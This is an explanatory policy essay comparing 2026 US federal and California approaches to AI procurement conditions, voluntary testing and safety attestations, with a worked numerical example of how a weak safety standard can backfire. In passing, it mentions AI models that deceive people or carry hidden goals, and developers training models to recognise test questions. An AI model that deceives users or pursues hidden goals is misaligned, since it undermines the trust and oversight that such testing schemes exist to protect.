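Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up voluntary testing that isn't tied to government purchasing. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before wider release, instead of 30. Tom's Hardware reports that a classified benchmark is used to decide which models the scheme covers, and that the National Security Agency sets the threshold. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't easily design a model to score just below the threshold, the way refrigerator makers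 aimed at the Energy Star requirement, but outsiders also can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

The scheme does not pay developers directly, though they may get early warning of a flaw and some goodwill. Officials will help choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model before the public does. An analyst at the Cato Institute warned that the government could use this role against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic called the order an important step despite its own conflict with the government.

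The completed scheme also covers a limited part of safety. It deals with hacking ability, so a developer that wants to do well in it has little reason to study whether its models deceive people. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift since the previous administration from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for strengthening the order with verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions. That will be difficult if the White House keeps the framework secret.

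### California's signed statements

In Executive Order N-5-26, California's governor instead gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications in which AI suppliers would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. It is unclear what the agencies recommended or whether the state has adopted any of it.

The order requires suppliers to explain their safeguards as well as provide a signature. The explanation could be useful, because a purchasing officer can ask how a filter works or notice that a supplier has described a safeguard its product doesn't have. But it isn't evidence that the safeguard works.

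Suppose two suppliers want the same state contract. One pays a lawyer $20,000 to write a policy against harmful bias and describe the company's review process. The other spends $500,000 testing its model on thousands of job applications, finds that it treats some groups unfairly, and fixes most of the problem. If the state asks only for an attestation and an explanation, both qualify, but the supplier that tested has an awkward result to explain. It may also have to charge more to cover the testing, so the state's purchasing rules could favour its competitor.

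An attestation can still help if a company checks its safeguards before an executive signs. False statements also carry legal risk but, as in defence contracts, the risk is greatest for precise claims. A supplier's lawyers will therefore prefer "we maintain a process to reduce harmful bias" to "our model rejects equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other", which someone could test and find to be false.

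The federal clause also relies on documents. According to Wiley, contractors can show compliance with statements from their subcontractors and records of vetting them. This is a reasonable way to check data handling, because a contractor can name the server that stores a file. It works less well for a model's behaviour, which the subcontractor itself may not understand.

California could fix much of this by asking suppliers which version they tested to support each claim, who ran the test, what it measured and what the result was. The state could then repeat a random sample of the tests on the version it bought. Small suppliers would need help with the cost, or permission to rely on the model developer's results when they hadn't changed the model much.

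### When a rule for contractors makes AI less safe

Both governments deal with whoever sells them the product, which is often not the company that built the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a theoretical market in which one company builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety and performance, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and the two share the revenue. It finds that a weak safety standard imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all.

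A simplified example shows how. Suppose each point of safety adds $8 million to revenue, which the two companies split equally. Their costs, in millions of dollars, are

developer's cost = d² and specialist's cost = s²,

where d and s are the points that each contributes. Each company gets $4 million for an extra point, so each adds points until the next one would cost that much. Both therefore contribute 2, and the product has a safety level of 4. Each company receives $16 million, spends $4 million and keeps $12 million.

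Now suppose the government requires the specialist's finished product, which already has a safety level of 4, to have a level of at least 3.5. The developer moves first, and it knows that the specialist must now make up any shortfall. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to add all 3.5 points itself, at a cost of $12.25 million. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business.

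| Rule | Developer's points | Specialist's points | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | $12 million | $12 million |
| Product must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | $14 million | $1.75 million |
| Developer must contribute 3, and product must reach 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | $15 million | $15 million |

Without the rule, the developer wouldn't try this, because the specialist would add only its usual 2 points and revenue would fall. The rule guarantees that someone else will do the work. In this example, any minimum between 3 and 4 lowers safety to that minimum. A minimum below 3 changes nothing, and one modestly above 4 improves safety.

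More encouragingly, Laufer and colleagues show that a well-chosen standard for both companies can leave both better off, as the last row illustrates. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only part of the revenue, so each does too little. A standard that binds both lets each invest knowing that the other will too.

This backfiring does not occur in Tsoy's 2026 model, where businesses such as travel agencies add to the developer's safety training until it reaches the total they want. They would make up for a developer that did less even without a rule, so a minimum below that total changes nothing. In the example above, however, the specialist adds 2 points regardless of how many the developer contributes, unless a rule forces it to add more.

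Real companies could behave either way. A hospital software company may be able to add a check on drug doses whether or not the model's developer did so. But it can't easily make up for the developer's failure to look for hidden goals in the model, because it lacks the access and staff. So backfiring is more plausible for safety work that only the developer can do well.

GSA's clause matches part of Laufer and colleagues' model. Legal 500 points out that contractors remain responsible even when they don't control the underlying model. They must pass requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this arrangement, writing that obligations should follow the data rather than "the model's authorship". A developer that runs its model for an agency on its own computers will usually handle such data. But if a contractor downloads the model and runs it on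 separate servers, the developer may never see government data, and so may have no duties under the clause.

But the clause sets no minimum level of safety, so it gives developers little reason to leave safety work to contractors. Developers would also be unlikely to make a model less safe for all their customers just to save money on the few that sell to the government. The risk that they leave safety work to contractors would grow if GSA added a weak safety test that applied only to the contractor, and if many private buyers copied that condition. GSA could avoid this by requiring evidence from the developer about the model and from the contractor about the finished product.

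### How much influence public buyers have

Direct federal spending on the leading models is small compared with their developers' revenue. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the company said it was earning revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year. The full value of the agreement would have been about 0.7% of that annual revenue if spread evenly over two years, or 1.4% if spent in one.

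AI companies have sometimes earned almost no direct revenue from sales to civilian agencies. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply their chatbots through GSA for $1. They may hope to win larger contracts later or to use the government's business to attract other buyers. Either motive would give GSA some influence over them despite the low price.

These amounts are enough to pay for testing but probably not for slower development. A developer that makes a 10% profit on a contract with $100 million of yearly sales would lose $10 million a year if it lost the contract. It would pay for a $1 million audit to keep the contract, but it wouldn't accept a release delay that cost it $50 million. A contract condition can therefore get a developer to run a test, but the developer may prefer to lose the contract if the test finds something expensive to fix.

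Strict terms can also drive developers away. Mondaq warned that the March draft might make selling through GSA uneconomic for companies that earn only a small share of their revenue there. The government would then have to buy from smaller, less capable suppliers. They would have much more to lose but less control over how the models behave.

The Anthropic case shows that the government has more influence when it can affect a developer's sales to other customers. Suppose defence contractors provide 5% of a developer's $14 billion in revenue. A designation that barred contractors from using the developer's models altogether would cost the developer $700 million a year, seven times the direct contract. The loss would be smaller if the ban covered only defence work. Still, Anthropic gave up its federal business and went to court rather than accept the department's terms. The same threat would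 be a powerful way to demand safety tests, but the government would have to convince suppliers that the tests weren't a pretext.

### Contract conditions, mandates and voluntary testing

Policy groups disagree about how far the government should go. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also proposed one of the tax credits, wants developers to pass a review before they can win federal contracts. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, favours mandatory vetting for developers of advanced models, whether or not they sell to the government. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, prefers voluntary testing.

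A voluntary scheme, a contract condition and a mandate would reach different developers. Suppose one developer already lets the government test its models, a second would do so only to win a federal contract, and a third sells nothing to the government and avoids testing. A voluntary scheme reaches the first, but if it pays that developer, it is probably paying for testing the developer would have allowed anyway. A contract condition also reaches the second. Only a mandate reaches the third, which may well be the one that most needs testing. A contract condition also protects federal users directly, but a dangerous model can harm the public even if no agency buys it.

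OpenAI has taken a position close to Third Way's. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that the company called for CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, and for independent audits and whistleblower protection. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. According to The Decoder, commercial interests probably also played a part, because large companies can more easily afford compulsory reviews, which could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

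One argument for voluntary testing is that developers cooperate more when they can't lose anything by failing. They have less reason to hide problems from the testers or train their models to recognise test questions. They may also give testers versions without safeguards and let their engineers discuss weaknesses openly. Developers have more to gain from gaming a test when passing it can win them a contract or permission to release a model. The drawback of voluntary testing is that a tester who finds a serious danger can only ask the developer to fix it.

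A mandate needs much better tests than a voluntary scheme, because a compulsory test that wrongly finds a safe model dangerous may keep a useful product off the market for months. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer can explain the error and carry on. The government's testing centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year, would also have to test every advanced model on time, or developers would be waiting for the government rather than fixing their models.

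Contract conditions give officials the most room to favour or punish particular companies. Agencies choose suppliers case by case, and under GSA's clause they can stop using a model at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even the reduced wording on objectivity left some room for an official to try to coerce a supplier. A review like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation wants would be safer from such pressure if Congress defined what the review could test, required written reasons for a failure and let the developer appeal to someone outside the agency buying the model.
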